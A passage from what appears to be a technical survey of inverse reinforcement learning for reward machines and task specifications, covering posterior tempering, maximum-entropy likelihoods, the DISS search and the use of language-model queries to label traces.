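Ordinary annealing would apply the exponent $1/T$ to the prior ratio as well. Topper and colleagues apply it only to the likelihood ratio because they want a high rationality coefficient $\beta$. A low $\beta$ can make wrong machines look more plausible than the true one, but a high $\beta$ and thousands of recorded actions produce likelihood ratios so large that a prior ratio of 3 has almost no effect. Tempering only the likelihood makes the two ratios comparable in size.

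### Keeping one observation in T

This modification changes the answer as well as the search. Let $K$ be the number of recorded actions. The logarithm of the final score is

$$\log P(R) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\log \pi_R(a_t \mid s_t,u_t) \;=\; \log P(R) + \frac{K}{T}\times(\text{average log-probability per action}).$$

Tempering gives the same score as keeping only a fraction $K/T$ of the actions, with the same average, and not tempering. Statisticians call the tempered distribution a power posterior. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) also describes the effect as an adjustment of the sample size.

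In the delivery task, five detours at $\beta = 10$ gave machine A ("coffee, then office") a posterior of 0.969. Setting $T = 5$ replaces each likelihood with its fifth root, which is the probability of a single detour. The posterior is then 0.596 for A, 0.105 for B and 0.298 for C, the same as if the learner had watched one trip.

Dividing $\beta$ by 5 would have a different effect from tempering. At $\beta = 2$, the five detours give A a posterior of 0.871. Lowering $\beta$ changes the prediction by making the modelled expert careless, whereas tempering leaves the prediction as sharp as before and makes each action count for less. The difference is large at the temperatures Topper and colleagues use. Dividing their $\beta$ of 50 by 300 would give an expert who was only 1.18 times as likely to choose a reward of 1 as to choose nothing.

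The table gives the settings and results for their three gridworlds. The number of possible machines is calculated assuming that plain cells have their own label and that the rewards are 0 and 1, or 0, 1 and 2 in Multi Coffee.

| | Recharge | Coffee | Multi Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine states | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Possible machines | $4.7 \times 10^{11}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{9}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{21}$ |
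| Demonstration (episodes × steps) | 1,000 × 25 | 100 × 100 | 300 × 100 |
| Proposals per run | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Temperature, first and last | 500,000 and 200 | 100,000 and 300 | 1,000,000 and 50 |
| Actions recorded (at most) | 25,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Equivalent number after tempering | 125 | 33 | 600 |
| Expert's average reward | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| Learner's average reward | 1.0 | 0.68 | 2.0 |

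In Coffee, then, 10,000 recorded actions are weighted as if there were only about 33. Multiplying the log score by $T$ does not change which machine scores highest, so this is equivalent to using the full likelihood and raising the prior to the power $T$. The factor of 3 against one extra transition becomes $3^{300}$. To be included in the Coffee machine, an extra transition has to raise the log-likelihood by $300 \times \log 3 \approx 330$, or 0.033 per recorded action. A rule that matters only in rare situations could easily fall short of this.

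The weight is even lower for most of the search. Halfway through a Recharge run, the temperature is about 8,800, so 25,000 actions count as about three, and the search is sampling machines almost as if from the prior. The temperature reaches its minimum only around step 1,940 of 2,000.

Miller and Dunson temper the likelihood for a good reason. Real data never quite follow the model, so an ordinary posterior becomes overconfident as the data accumulate. They also note that tempering helps samplers move between separate peaks. In their method, the power depends on how large a sample could plausibly pass for output of the model. Read this way, the Coffee setting means that about 33 actions could pass for the work of a Boltzmann expert, which would be an extraordinary amount of distrust of the model. Topper and colleagues give a different reason. They pick the final temperature so that similar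 machines do not usually differ by orders of magnitude in their posteriors, and so that the prior still has some influence. This is a sensible way to tune a search, but the spread of the tempered distribution was chosen by hand, so it doesn't measure how uncertain the learner ought to be.

Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, call the choice of power an open question and prove that the usual normal approximation for the posterior mean breaks down at a power of about $1/\sqrt{K}$. The theorem doesn't apply to reward machines, which have no posterior mean, but it gives a sense of scale. In Coffee, $1/\sqrt{K}$ is 0.01, and Topper and colleagues use 0.0033.

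A search can also use tempering and still finish at the true posterior. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) tempers only the likelihood, much as Topper and colleagues do, but lowers the temperature to 1, whereas they stop at 50, 200 or 300. Their output is therefore the MAP estimate of a power posterior, which may differ from the MAP estimate of the true posterior.

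### The three gridworlds

In Recharge, a world borrowed from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, the expert tries to reach a charging station while avoiding lava and water. If it gets wet, it has to dry off on a towel before recharging. Coffee is the office grid with a 10% chance of slipping sideways on each move. Multi Coffee has no slipping and two coffee machines. Strong coffee earns a reward of 2 at the office, and weak coffee earns 1.

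For each world, Topper and colleagues ran the search three times with $\beta = 50$ and kept the machine with the highest score. They then calculated the optimal policy for that machine and ran it in the same world for 100 episodes, counting the true reward.

The learner matched the expert in Recharge and beat it in the other two environments. It could do this because the likelihood allows for mistakes. Even at $\beta = 50$, a Boltzmann expert choosing between two moves that differ in value by 0.01 picks the worse one 38% of the time. The learner can attribute such mistakes to noise, recover the reward behind the expert's behavior, and then plan for that reward without noise. A learner that copied the expert's action frequencies would have copied its mistakes too. In Multi Coffee, the expert averaged 1.37 because it often delivered weak coffee or none, while the learner averaged 2.0 by delivering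 strong coffee every time.

The gap in Coffee between 0.55 and 0.68 is less certain than it looks. If each episode's reward is 0 or 1, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 0.05, so the gap is just under two standard errors of the difference. Stronger evidence than the score is that the inferred machine is exactly the true one, which three runs of 1,000 proposals found among 2.2 billion possibilities.

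The other two machines contain errors that the scores don't show. In Recharge, the learner did not learn that recharging while wet earns no reward. Topper and colleagues point out that the expert was rarely in that situation, and the heavy tempering probably weakened the influence of those few episodes. The mistake didn't lower the score because the best route has no water on it. If someone moved the water onto that route, the learner would walk through it and recharge while wet.

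The error in Multi Coffee is that the inferred machine lets the agent carry on as if it had weak coffee after it steps on a decoration with strong coffee, whereas the true machine ends the episode. Both machines lead to the same optimal behaviour, which avoids decorations. The prior gives both versions of that entry the same probability, $2/15$, and gives a higher probability to a third version in which the decoration does nothing. So the demonstrations seem to have shown that stepping on a decoration is bad, but not how bad.

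A posterior would be most useful for entries like these. With thousands of actions recorded, it would probably be highly concentrated for the main steps of the task and spread out for the situations that the expert avoided. A single machine fills in every entry without showing which ones are uncertain.

### How much the experiments establish

They show that the search can work when the learner knows the dynamics and the labels and is given the true number of machine states and the set of possible rewards. Knowing the possible rewards matters, since the learner could tell a reward of 2 from a reward of 1 only because both the scale and $\beta$ were fixed. Topper and colleagues set $\beta$ by trial, raising it if the inferred machine fits the data badly. A later section covers the effects of a wrong $\beta$.

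Keeping the best of three runs is fair because the score doesn't use the true machine, but reporting only the best run hides how reliable the search is. If a single run succeeded half the time, the best of three would succeed 88% of the time. Topper and colleagues also don't vary the number of demonstrations, so we can't tell whether Coffee needed 100 episodes or five.

Topper and colleagues base their comparison with other methods on estimated computing time. The 2017 method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, which infers pass-or-fail tasks, first has to work out which tasks are special cases of which others. It did this for 930 candidates. Topper and colleagues did not run it because they estimate that their own problems involve millions of candidates, and therefore trillions of pairs and weeks or months of computing. They do not consider the search method in *Demonstration Informed Specification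 Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which avoids that step and can identify a task from one or two demonstrations.

### Sampling the posterior itself

With $n$ fixed, a few changes would turn the search into a sampler. At $T = 1$, the rule in step 4 is the one Ramachandran and Amir used, and a chain that follows it for long enough visits each machine in proportion to its posterior probability. The learner would hold $p$ fixed and keep all the machines it visits, not just the best one. Step 2 would also need a small change, because some machines have more invalid neighbours than others, so redrawing invalid proposals makes some moves more likely than their reverses. If the chain instead stays where it is whenever a proposal is invalid, each move is again as likely to be proposed as its reverse.

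At $T = 1$, the chain could stay on one peak for the whole run because of the huge likelihood ratios that led Topper and colleagues to raise the temperature. They mention parallel tempering, which runs several chains at different temperatures and swaps states between them, as a possible improvement to their search. It would also suit a sampler, because the chain at $T = 1$ still targets the true posterior.

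A sampler can appear to work and still miss part of the posterior. *Generalizing Metropolis-Hastings for DAG Sampling* (2026) tests samplers for causal graphs on networks small enough that the posterior is known, and finds that one type of move fails to cover it. The same check is possible for small reward machines. With three states, two labels and two rewards, there are $6^6 = 46{,}656$ possible tables, and a computer could solve a small grid for each one.

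Strelioff and Crutchfield (2013), in *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes*, did something similar for machines that generate sequences of 0s and 1s. They listed all 36,660 machines of a certain class with up to five states, none of them equivalent to a smaller machine, and calculated the exact posterior probability of each. They found that estimates from the MAP machine often understate the uncertainty compared with estimates from the whole posterior, especially when the data sequence is short. Their likelihood has a closed formula, but computing a reward machine's likelihood requires solving a planning problem for each candidate.

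Pfau, Bartlett and Wood (2010), in *Probabilistic Deterministic Infinite Automata*, tested whether averaging improves predictions. They sampled automata that predict the next character of a text, and compared the averaged predictions with those of the single best automaton. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options remaining for the next character. Averaging lowered it from 5.46 to 5.13 on *Alice in Wonderland*, but both methods scored 3.72 on mouse DNA, so the benefit evidently depends on the data. For reward machines, the equivalent would be to average the predicted actions, or the value of a plan, over the sampled machines.

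Topper and colleagues propose that a future learner ask the expert what to do in the states where the learner is most uncertain. A posterior would be useful for this, because a single machine can't show which states those are.

### When the number of states is unknown

If $n$ is unknown, the tables change size during the search. Topper and colleagues suggest adapting a method from *Reversible jump Markov chain Monte Carlo computation and Bayesian model determination* (Green, 1995) that lets a sampler jump between models with different numbers of parameters. Most of the technical difficulty in Green's method comes from continuous parameters, but the entries of a reward machine take only finitely many values. The ordinary acceptance rule is therefore enough, provided the sampler accounts for the probability of proposing each jump and its reverse.

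The remaining problem is to find jumps that the sampler will sometimes accept. The same problem arises with hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence using unobserved states, and the methods used there could serve as a model. The sampler in *Hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states* (2024) either splits a randomly chosen state in two or combines the two most similar states. *Bayesian inference for continuous-time hidden Markov models* (2021) alternates such moves with ordinary updates that keep the number of states fixed.

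A natural way to split a reward machine's state would be to copy its row in both tables and send each incoming transition to one of the two copies at random. The new machine gives the same reward as the old one after every history, so the likelihood doesn't change. Later moves can alter one of the copies. In the delivery task, splitting the only state of the "office" machine gives two states that both reward the office. If "coffee" leads from the first to the second, removing the first state's reward turns the machine into "coffee, then office".

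Topper and colleagues leave their prior unnormalised, which is harmless while $n$ is fixed. When $n$ varies, the share of invalid tables changes with it, so the normalising constant no longer cancels, and the learner also needs a prior on $n$. Strelioff and Crutchfield penalise size directly, and in most of their examples each extra state divides the prior by $e^4 \approx 55$, which they describe as conservative. With little data, this penalty favours machines of one or two states, but a few thousand symbols are enough to establish a larger one.

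Pfau and colleagues avoid jumps by giving their automata infinitely many states, with a prior that favors transitions to states already in use. A finite text can visit only finitely many states, so the sampler stores only the transitions the text uses and draws others from the prior when a proposed change requires them. On data from three artificial grammars with up to seven states, the average number of states in the samples approached the true number as the data grew.

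This shortcut would not carry over directly to reward machines. A transition that never occurs in the data has no effect on the likelihood in a text-generating automaton, but it can have a large effect in a reward machine, because the expert plans around it. For example, an expert may take a long way round a decoration because of the transition it would trigger, so that transition never occurs in the demonstrations. The sampler would therefore have to fill in every transition the expert could have triggered, including those it never did.

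Other researchers have sampled from the posterior over an expert's controller, a finite-state machine that reads observations and outputs actions. *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Priors for Reinforcement Learning* (Doshi-Velez, Wingate and colleagues, 2010) does this with no limit on the number of states, and combines the controllers with models of the world. It too uses tempering where the term linking the expert's policy to a world model is too sharply peaked. *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning* (Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl, 2016) infers how complex the expert's representation is, without assuming that the expert acts optimally. Scoring a controller doesn't require solving a planning problem, so sampling takes much less computation. But a controller leaves out the reward, which an apprentice would need in a new building.

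Recent work on reward machines has taken other approaches. Shehab and colleagues, for example, let their learner choose which trajectories to extend, so that it needs less data. Work on learning computer programs from examples has stayed closer to Bayesian inference. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) uses a language model as the prior over programs and picks the inputs whose outputs would be most informative. On the CodeARC benchmark, this raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over the language model alone. A language model might also make a better prior over reward machines than a count of self-transitions, since it could use the meanings of the labels to rate "coffee, then office" above "decoration, then office". But the rest of the method depends on an oracle that gives the correct output for any input. For a reward machine, the oracle would have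 to give the reward for any history, and a learner with only demonstrations doesn't have one.

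## Maximum-entropy inference of pass-or-fail tasks: Vazquez-Chanlatte, Seshia and colleagues

Topper and colleagues' learner has to solve a planning problem for every candidate machine. If the reward is pass-or-fail, a learner can use a likelihood that takes much less computation. A pass-or-fail machine gives a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if the history meets some condition, and 0 otherwise. Such a task is called a specification, and is defined by the set of traces (sequences of states and actions) that count as success. Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte, Sanjit Seshia and their co-authors developed this idea in stages, starting with a formula that needs only two numbers per candidate.

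### Two success rates

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, compare the demonstrators' success rate $p$ at a candidate task $\varphi$ with the success rate $q$ of uniformly random actions. Of the many distributions over traces with success rate $p$, the one with maximum entropy, given the environment's dynamics, makes the probability of a trace $\xi$ proportional to $P_0(\xi)\,e^{\lambda\varphi(\xi)}$, where $P_0(\xi)$ is the trace's probability under random actions and $\varphi(\xi)$ is 1 if the trace passes and 0 if it fails.

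Since $\varphi(\xi)$ takes only two values, every passing trace has its random probability multiplied by the same factor, and every failing trace by another. The passing traces have a total probability of $q$ under random actions and must end up with $p$, so their factor is $p/q$. The same argument for the failing traces gives

$$P(\xi \mid \varphi) = P_0(\xi) \times \begin{cases} p/q & \text{if } \xi \text{ passes},\\ (1-p)/(1-q) & \text{if } \xi \text{ fails}.\end{cases}$$

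Now take $N$ independent demonstrations and estimate $p$ as the share of them that pass. The factors $P_0(\xi)$ are the same for every candidate and drop out, which leaves

$$\log P(D \mid \varphi) = \text{const} + N\left[p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two success rates, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A task scores well if the demonstrators pass it far more often than expected by chance.

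| Candidate task | Demonstrations passed, out of 10 | Random success rate $q$ | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to pass by accident | 9 | 0.1 | 17.6 |
| Easy to pass by accident | 9 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Anything counts | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Opposite of the hard task | 1 | 0.9 | 17.6 |

The hard task scores 15.3 nats higher than the easy one, or odds of about 4.5 million to one, although the demonstrators passed both equally often. "Anything counts" scores zero because a random agent also passes it every time, so a perfect record is no evidence that the demonstrators were trying to pass it.

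The last row shows a flaw in the formula. Passing a task unusually often means failing its opposite unusually often, so someone who fetches coffee looks just as much like someone trying, and failing, to avoid delivering it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues remove this symmetry by assigning zero prior probability to any task at which the demonstrators do worse than chance.

If every demonstration passes, the score becomes $N\ln(1/q)$, so the highest-scoring task is the one least likely to be passed by chance. In the extreme case, that task is "produce one of exactly these ten traces". The method avoids this answer only because it isn't among the candidates.

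The formula also estimates $p$ separately for each candidate, whereas a fully Bayesian learner would average over the possible values of $p$. The difference is small here. With a uniform prior on $p$ between $q$ and 1, the scores of 17.6 and 2.3 would fall by 1.3 and 0.6.

### Searching 930 candidates

Calculating $q$ exactly means counting the ways to pass, which is intractable in general and took about 0.4 seconds per candidate in the experiment. The search therefore avoids this calculation where possible. Every trace that passes "recharge and avoid lava" also passes "recharge", so the first task is narrower and has a lower $q$. If both tasks accept the same demonstrations, the narrower one must score at least as high, so the search doesn't need to calculate $q$ for the broader one.

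The candidates form a lattice, a partial order that runs from "nothing counts" at the bottom to "anything counts" at the top. The search works upwards, one level at a time:

1. Count the demonstrations that the candidate accepts.
2. If a candidate directly below it accepts the same number, skip it.
3. Otherwise calculate $q$ and the score, and keep the best candidate so far.

The tests used the grid that Topper and colleagues later reused for Recharge. The robot started with the rules that it should recharge and avoid lava, and was meant to infer the rule about drying off from five demonstrations. The 930 candidate rules came from a small grammar of temporal formulas and included odd ones such as "be wet before entering lava".

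The search found exactly the right rule in about 95 seconds, after calculating $q$ for 172 candidates. It needed so few demonstrations partly because two of the three rules were given in advance. A separate computation with a logic solver determined which candidates are narrower than others, but its result doesn't depend on the environment's dynamics and can be reused in any world with the same labels.

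### When luck counts as skill

This likelihood has a serious weakness in random environments. Suppose success depends entirely on a coin toss, which the expert cannot influence. Random actions pass the task "heads" half the time. If nine of ten tosses come up heads, the formula favors "heads" over "anything counts" by 3.7 nats, or about 40 to 1. Maximum entropy matches the success rate of 0.9 by making heads more likely, as though the expert could choose how the coin lands.

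Another limitation is that the formula uses only whether a demonstration passed. A failed trace multiplies a task's likelihood by $(1-p)/(1-q)$, which is below 1 for any task the demonstrators usually pass, regardless of what the agent was evidently trying to do.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia illustrate both problems with a single failed demonstration. The agent heads for a yellow tile while steering around red ones, but the wind blows it off course. A person watching can easily guess the intended task. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia scored the candidate tasks over a 15-step horizon, with a 1/32 chance of slipping on each step and an assumed success rate of 0.9. The 2017 formula gave the true task the lowest log-likelihood of the candidates, −3.17 relative to "anything counts". "Avoid red" scored −2.83 and "reach yellow" scored −3.16.

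Maximum causal entropy gave the true task more than three times the likelihood of any of these alternatives. That is modest evidence, but it comes from a single trace in which the agent failed. The agent's efforts to get back on course now count in favour of the task.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia apply the soft Bellman equations given earlier by assigning a reward of $\beta$ at the end of any trace that passes and nothing before that. The modelled expert's success rate rises with $\beta$, so a binary search can find, for each candidate task, the $\beta$ that matches the demonstrators' success rate.

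### From a tree of histories to a decision diagram

Since the task may depend on the whole history, the direct way to solve these equations is to build a tree of every possible history. In the tree, the agent's decisions alternate with chance events, and each leaf is a complete trace marked 1 or 0. With four moves and a possible slip at each step, ten steps produce $8^{10}$ leaves, about 1.07 billion.

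Most of that tree is redundant. Once the agent has touched lava, for example, nothing it does can change the result. Two rules shrink the tree without changing the task:

- if all the branches from a node lead to identical subtrees, remove the node;
- if two subtrees are identical, keep one copy and point to it from both places.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia encode each action as a few bits and each chance event as a few fair coin flips. The compressed tree is then a binary decision diagram, a data structure that hardware designers have used for decades to represent yes-or-no functions. They can build it from smaller diagrams for the dynamics and the task, without ever building the full tree.

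The soft Bellman equations need one correction on the compressed diagram. If all $|A|$ of the agent's actions lead to the value $v$, the log-sum-exp gives $v + \ln|A|$, so each decision that the diagram omits must still add $\ln|A|$. The $\log 2$ at the fork in the road map is the same effect. An omitted chance event adds nothing, because the average of equal values is that value.

Let $T$ be the number of steps, $c$ the number of coin flips per step, and $U$ the states of an automaton that checks the task. The number of nodes is at most

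$$T\,(\log_2|A| + c)\;\cdot\;2^c\,|A|\,|S|\,|U|.$$

The first factor is the number of bits in a trace. The second bounds how many situations the diagram has to distinguish at each bit, since only the environment state, the machine state and the current step's action and coin flips can affect what follows. The diagram's size therefore grows linearly with episode length, whereas the tree's grows exponentially. The bound holds for the smallest automaton that checks the task, even if that automaton is unknown.

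The bound is very loose in practice. For an 8-by-8 grid with four moves, ten steps and five coin flips to represent a 1/32 chance, it is 573,440 nodes per machine state, while the largest diagram in the experiment had 1,913 nodes in total. A fairer comparison is with the ordinary product process with the time step added to each state, which would have 2,560 entries per machine state. The "avoid lava" task needs two machine states, so its product process would have 5,120 entries, compared with 1,797 nodes in its diagram. The product process therefore accounts for most of the reduction from the bound, and the diagram reduces the size by a further factor of about three.

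### Eight candidates and six demonstrations

For this experiment, a demonstrator supplied six traces in a grid where each move had a 1/32 chance of slipping to the left. The full task combined the same three rules, with a limit of ten steps. One of the six traces failed because the agent kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off, and the learner was not told which one.

| Candidate | Nodes in the diagram | Log-likelihood relative to "anything counts" |
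|---|---|---|
| Anything counts | 1 | 0 |
| Avoid lava | 1,797 | −22 |
| Recharge | 1,628 | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | 850 | −10 |
| Avoid lava; recharge | 523 | 4 |
| Avoid lava; don't recharge while wet | 1,913 | −2 |
| Recharge; don't recharge while wet | 1,842 | 15 |
| All three rules | 577 | 27 |

Despite the failed demonstration, the true task scores 12 nats higher than the next-best candidate, which gives odds of about 160,000 to 1 with equal priors. Building each diagram took two seconds or less.

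The three rules score −22, 5 and −10 separately, a total of −27, but the task that combines them scores +27. A learner that tested rules one at a time would discard two of the three. This interaction between rules makes it hard to search for a task piece by piece. The experiment did not include a search. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia chose the eight candidates themselves, and they named the choice of candidates and the choice of prior as open problems.

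They also prove that the numerical rewards for passing and failing don't matter. If passing pays $a$ and failing pays $b$, the expected reward is $b + (a-b)p$, so fixing the expected reward is the same as fixing the success rate $p$. The fitted $\beta$ absorbs the scale, so the expert model, and hence the likelihood, stays the same. (The paper's condition is that $a$ and $b$ are not both zero, but the argument requires them to be different.) This is an advantage over Topper and colleagues' setting, where the learner needs to know the possible rewards in advance.

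### Letting the demonstrations suggest the next candidate

In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (DISS), Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues address how to choose candidates, now from the infinite set of all deterministic finite automata over the event labels. Such an automaton is a reward machine whose only output is whether it ends in an accepting state.

DISS looks for the automaton with the lowest energy,

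$$U(\varphi) = \text{size}(\varphi) - \theta\ln P(D \mid \varphi),$$

where the size is the number of bits needed to write the automaton down and $\theta$ is a weight, set to 1 in the experiments. If the posterior is proportional to $e^{-U}$, the first term is a prior under which each extra bit divides the probability by $e$, and the second is the surprise of the demonstrations, their negative log-likelihood. The prior is proper: there are at most $2^L$ automata with descriptions of length $L$, so their total weight is at most $(2/e)^L$, and these terms have a finite sum.

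The central idea is to convert a demonstration, which carries no label, into guesses about which traces pass and which fail. Software for finding small automata that fit labelled examples already exists. DISS repeats the following steps:

1. Find small automata that are consistent with the current labelled examples, and draw one at random, with a preference for the smallest.
2. Use a maximum-causal-entropy planner to predict how an expert with this task would behave, and find a point where the demonstrations are surprising.
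3. Pick a trace that leaves the demonstrations at that point, and reverse its label.
4. Accept or reject the new candidate by simulated annealing on the energy, and every ten iterations return to one of the best sets of examples so far.

Step 2 uses a gradient. An expert could depart from the recorded path at any point $k$ along it. Let $V_k$ be the soft value of all the ways of departing there. These values determine the probability of every recorded action. If $n_{ij}$ counts how often the demonstrations go from point $i$ to point $j$ by an action, then the surprise $h$ satisfies

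$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial V_k} = \sum_{(i,j)} n_{ij}\,(p_{ik} - p_{jk}),$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the modelled expert, starting from $i$, follows the recorded path as far as $k$ and departs there. If the recorded action made a departure at $k$ less likely, that departure was competing with what the expert chose, and lowering its value makes the demonstrations less surprising. DISS then takes a trace that departs at $k$ and passes the current task, and labels it a failure. If the gradient is negative, it takes a failing trace and labels it a success. (As printed, the rule for choosing $k$ gives the largest gradients the lowest probability, which contradicts the explanation around it and is presumably a sign error.)

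In the delivery task, suppose the current candidate is "office" and the expert took the detour past the coffee. Both routes pass, so the model gives the detour a probability of only one half. The gradient at the junction is positive, and DISS labels the direct trip a failure. The smallest automaton that fits this example rejects everything. Under that automaton the detour fails too, and the gradient now leads DISS to label it a success. The smallest automaton that accepts "coffee, office" and rejects "office" checks only for coffee.

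That answer is reasonable because every episode in the delivery task ends at the office anyway, so "coffee" and "coffee, then office" are policy-equivalent and the prior favors the shorter one. The difference would matter in a building where the expert could stop elsewhere.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested DISS on the lava-and-water grid in two versions. In the first, the learner saw two complete demonstrations and had no prior knowledge of the task. The agent went straight to the recharging tile in one demonstration, and in the other it slipped into the water, visited a drying tile, and then recharged. In the second version, the learner saw only the beginning of the demonstration with the slip, but already knew that the task included recharging and avoiding lava.

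They compared DISS with two baselines, one that lists automata from the smallest upwards and one that runs DISS with the surprising point chosen at random. DISS found low-energy automata in far fewer iterations than either, taking fewer than six with prior knowledge. Without prior knowledge, its energy dropped sharply at around iteration 15, when it learned that touching lava is an irreversible failure. In both versions it learned that the agent must dry off between water and recharging.

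DISS had a smaller advantage in running time. Without prior knowledge, DISS took 542 seconds, the enumeration 617 and random points 764. With prior knowledge, DISS took 353 seconds, the enumeration 820 and random points 464. Planning takes most of the time, and DISS often returns to automata it has already solved, so the authors consider iterations the fairer measure. They also helped all the methods somewhat by deleting blank tiles from the labelled examples and merging repeated colours, which favours automata that don't count.

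Annealing probably contributes little to these results. The temperature starts at 101 and is still 86 at iteration 15, so the search accepts a candidate that is 10 nats worse about nine times in ten. The conjectured labels provide most of the guidance, but they can also mislead the search. If two actions have the same effect, DISS may treat one as a competing alternative to the other and label the demonstration a failure. To fix this, the paper proposes treating actions as equivalent until some candidate task gives them different values.

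The learned automata differ from the true one mainly in what they accept after the agent has recharged. Demonstrations in this grid with a 15-step horizon can't reveal those rules, and many of the alternative automata have exactly the same energy. For the same reason, no search could infer "avoid lava" from demonstrations in a grid without lava.

### Asking a language model about the task

A written description of the task can supply what the demonstrations leave out. To use one, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L\*LM*, add a language model to DISS. They found that a language model asked to write an automaton produced a seemingly random structure, so they ask it simpler questions. The automaton learner finds the two smallest automata that fit the current examples, picks a sequence that only one of them accepts, and asks the language model whether that sequence passes.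 The language model may answer "yes" or "no", which adds a labelled example, or "unsure", which has no effect.

The experiment used the two demonstrations from the lava-and-water grid and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that is weak by today's standards. With no questions allowed, the method is the original DISS, which failed to reach the true automaton's energy within the iteration limit. With up to 32 questions per iteration, many runs found exactly the right automaton, and others found automata that were barely distinguishable from it given the demonstrations. Even with all three rules in the prompt, the learner needed 5 to 15 rounds of DISS, so the description was not enough by itself. When the prompt left out the rule about drying off, the demonstrations largely made up for the omission.

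Letting the language model answer "unsure" improved the results. Without that option, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then answered anyway, and the learner built the invented answer into the automaton. L\*, the classic algorithm for learning automata from questions, did worse than the method that asks only about disagreements between small automata, because L\* asks many inconsequential questions and each one is another chance for a wrong answer.

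In Bayesian terms, the description acts as a prior. A labelled example is a very strong prior because it gives zero probability to every automaton that disagrees with it. A wrong answer from the language model therefore excludes the true task until DISS conjectures an example that corrects the error. A less strict method would assume that each answer is right with probability, for example, 0.9, and multiply the odds of automata that agree with it over those that disagree by 9.

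In the delivery task with a known label and $\beta = 10$, five detours gave "coffee, then office" a posterior of 0.969. Suppose the language model wrongly classifies reaching the office without coffee as success. If we treat this answer as a hard constraint, "office" is the only possible task. If we treat it as 90% reliable, the probability of "office" rises from 0.0002 to only about 0.002, and "coffee, then office" remains the most probable task.

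A description is most useful for distinguishing policy-equivalent machines, but demonstrations can't correct its mistakes about them. When X held either coffee or mail and the learner couldn't see which, "coffee, then office" and "mail, then office" each had a posterior of almost exactly 0.5. An answer from the language model that delivering mail does not count raises the posterior of the coffee task to 0.90. If that answer is wrong, the posterior will stay at 0.90 however many deliveries the learner watches.

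Asking again may not help either, because a language model's answers to the same question are not independent. If they were, three answers with 90% reliability would raise 0.90 to 0.999. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, asked GPT-4o-mini 30 times whether each of a set of binary numbers was a multiple of three. For several numbers it was wrong more than half the time. In such cases, taking a majority vote over more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

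The same group had already criticised L\*LM for lacking any guarantee against such errors. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2024), in *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning*, assume that the language model may be persistently wrong about individual sequences, but that a separate, reliable source can supply a counterexample whenever the learner proposes a wrong automaton. Their 2026 algorithm, CAPAL, uses statistics to limit the effect of wrong answers. To decide whether two histories lead to the same machine state, it adds many endings to both and counts how often the answers differ. If the histories are equivalent and each answer is wrong with probability $\eta$, the answers should differ at a rate of $2\eta(1-\eta)$, or 18% for $\eta = 0.1$. A much higher rate indicates two different machine states.

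CAPAL provably reaches the right automaton, but the proof relies on exact counterexamples. A simulator that can check success can supply them, but a demonstration can't, because even an expert's failed attempt is unlabeled.

*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) applies this approach to Minecraft. It uses GPT-5.5 to judge sequences and finds counterexamples in the game itself. CEDAR learns automata for skills and for constraints such as "sleep at night", and combines them so that the agent must satisfy both. When the task was to find a diamond and sleep at night, it did both in all five trials. Two agents that write their own code, each tested with and without explicit checks, never did both in five trials per condition.

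The method depends on the event labels as well as the answers. If the language model leaves a relevant label out of the alphabet, the automaton can't express that part of the instruction, and the agent may reach an accepting state without anyone noticing the omission. Running an automaton in the game doesn't expose every error either. When Chen and colleagues deliberately damaged correct automata, it exposed the fault 94% of the time on average, but only 49% of the time for emerald ore. People had to supply eight counterexamples for the "sleep at night" rule, and an incorrect counterexample could have led to the wrong rule.

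A learner that can observe rewards has another defence, because it can test a suggested task directly against them. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a language model suggests whole automata as hints for learning a reward machine, and the algorithm can remove a suggestion during the run. The closest equivalent for a learner with only demonstrations is to check whether the suggested task makes the expert's behaviour surprising.

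### What a pass-or-fail reward leaves out

Even a pass-or-fail task can express a preference for speed if each step carries some risk of ending the episode. If the episode continues with probability 0.9 at each step, the chance of completing a delivery that takes $n$ steps is $0.9^n$, which equals the discounted reward in the delivery task.

A pass-or-fail specification can't express degrees of success. Topper and colleagues' Multi Coffee world gives a reward of 2 for strong coffee and 1 for weak, but a specification has to count weak coffee as either a full success or a failure. Suppose ten demonstrations deliver strong coffee six times, weak coffee three times and nothing once, and that random actions deliver each kind 5% of the time. By the 2017 formula, "deliver any coffee" scores 17.6 nats and "deliver strong coffee" scores 11.4. The learner would choose "deliver any coffee", and an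 apprentice given that task would have no reason to prefer strong coffee.

An expert model with three separate outcomes would score 18.1 on the same data, only 0.5 nats better, so ten deliveries are weak evidence that the expert prefers strong coffee. But the gap grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and a learner restricted to pass-or-fail tasks can't use that evidence. With three outcomes, however, the fitted $\beta$ no longer absorbs all the reward values, only their overall scale, so the learner still has to infer how much better strong coffee is than weak.

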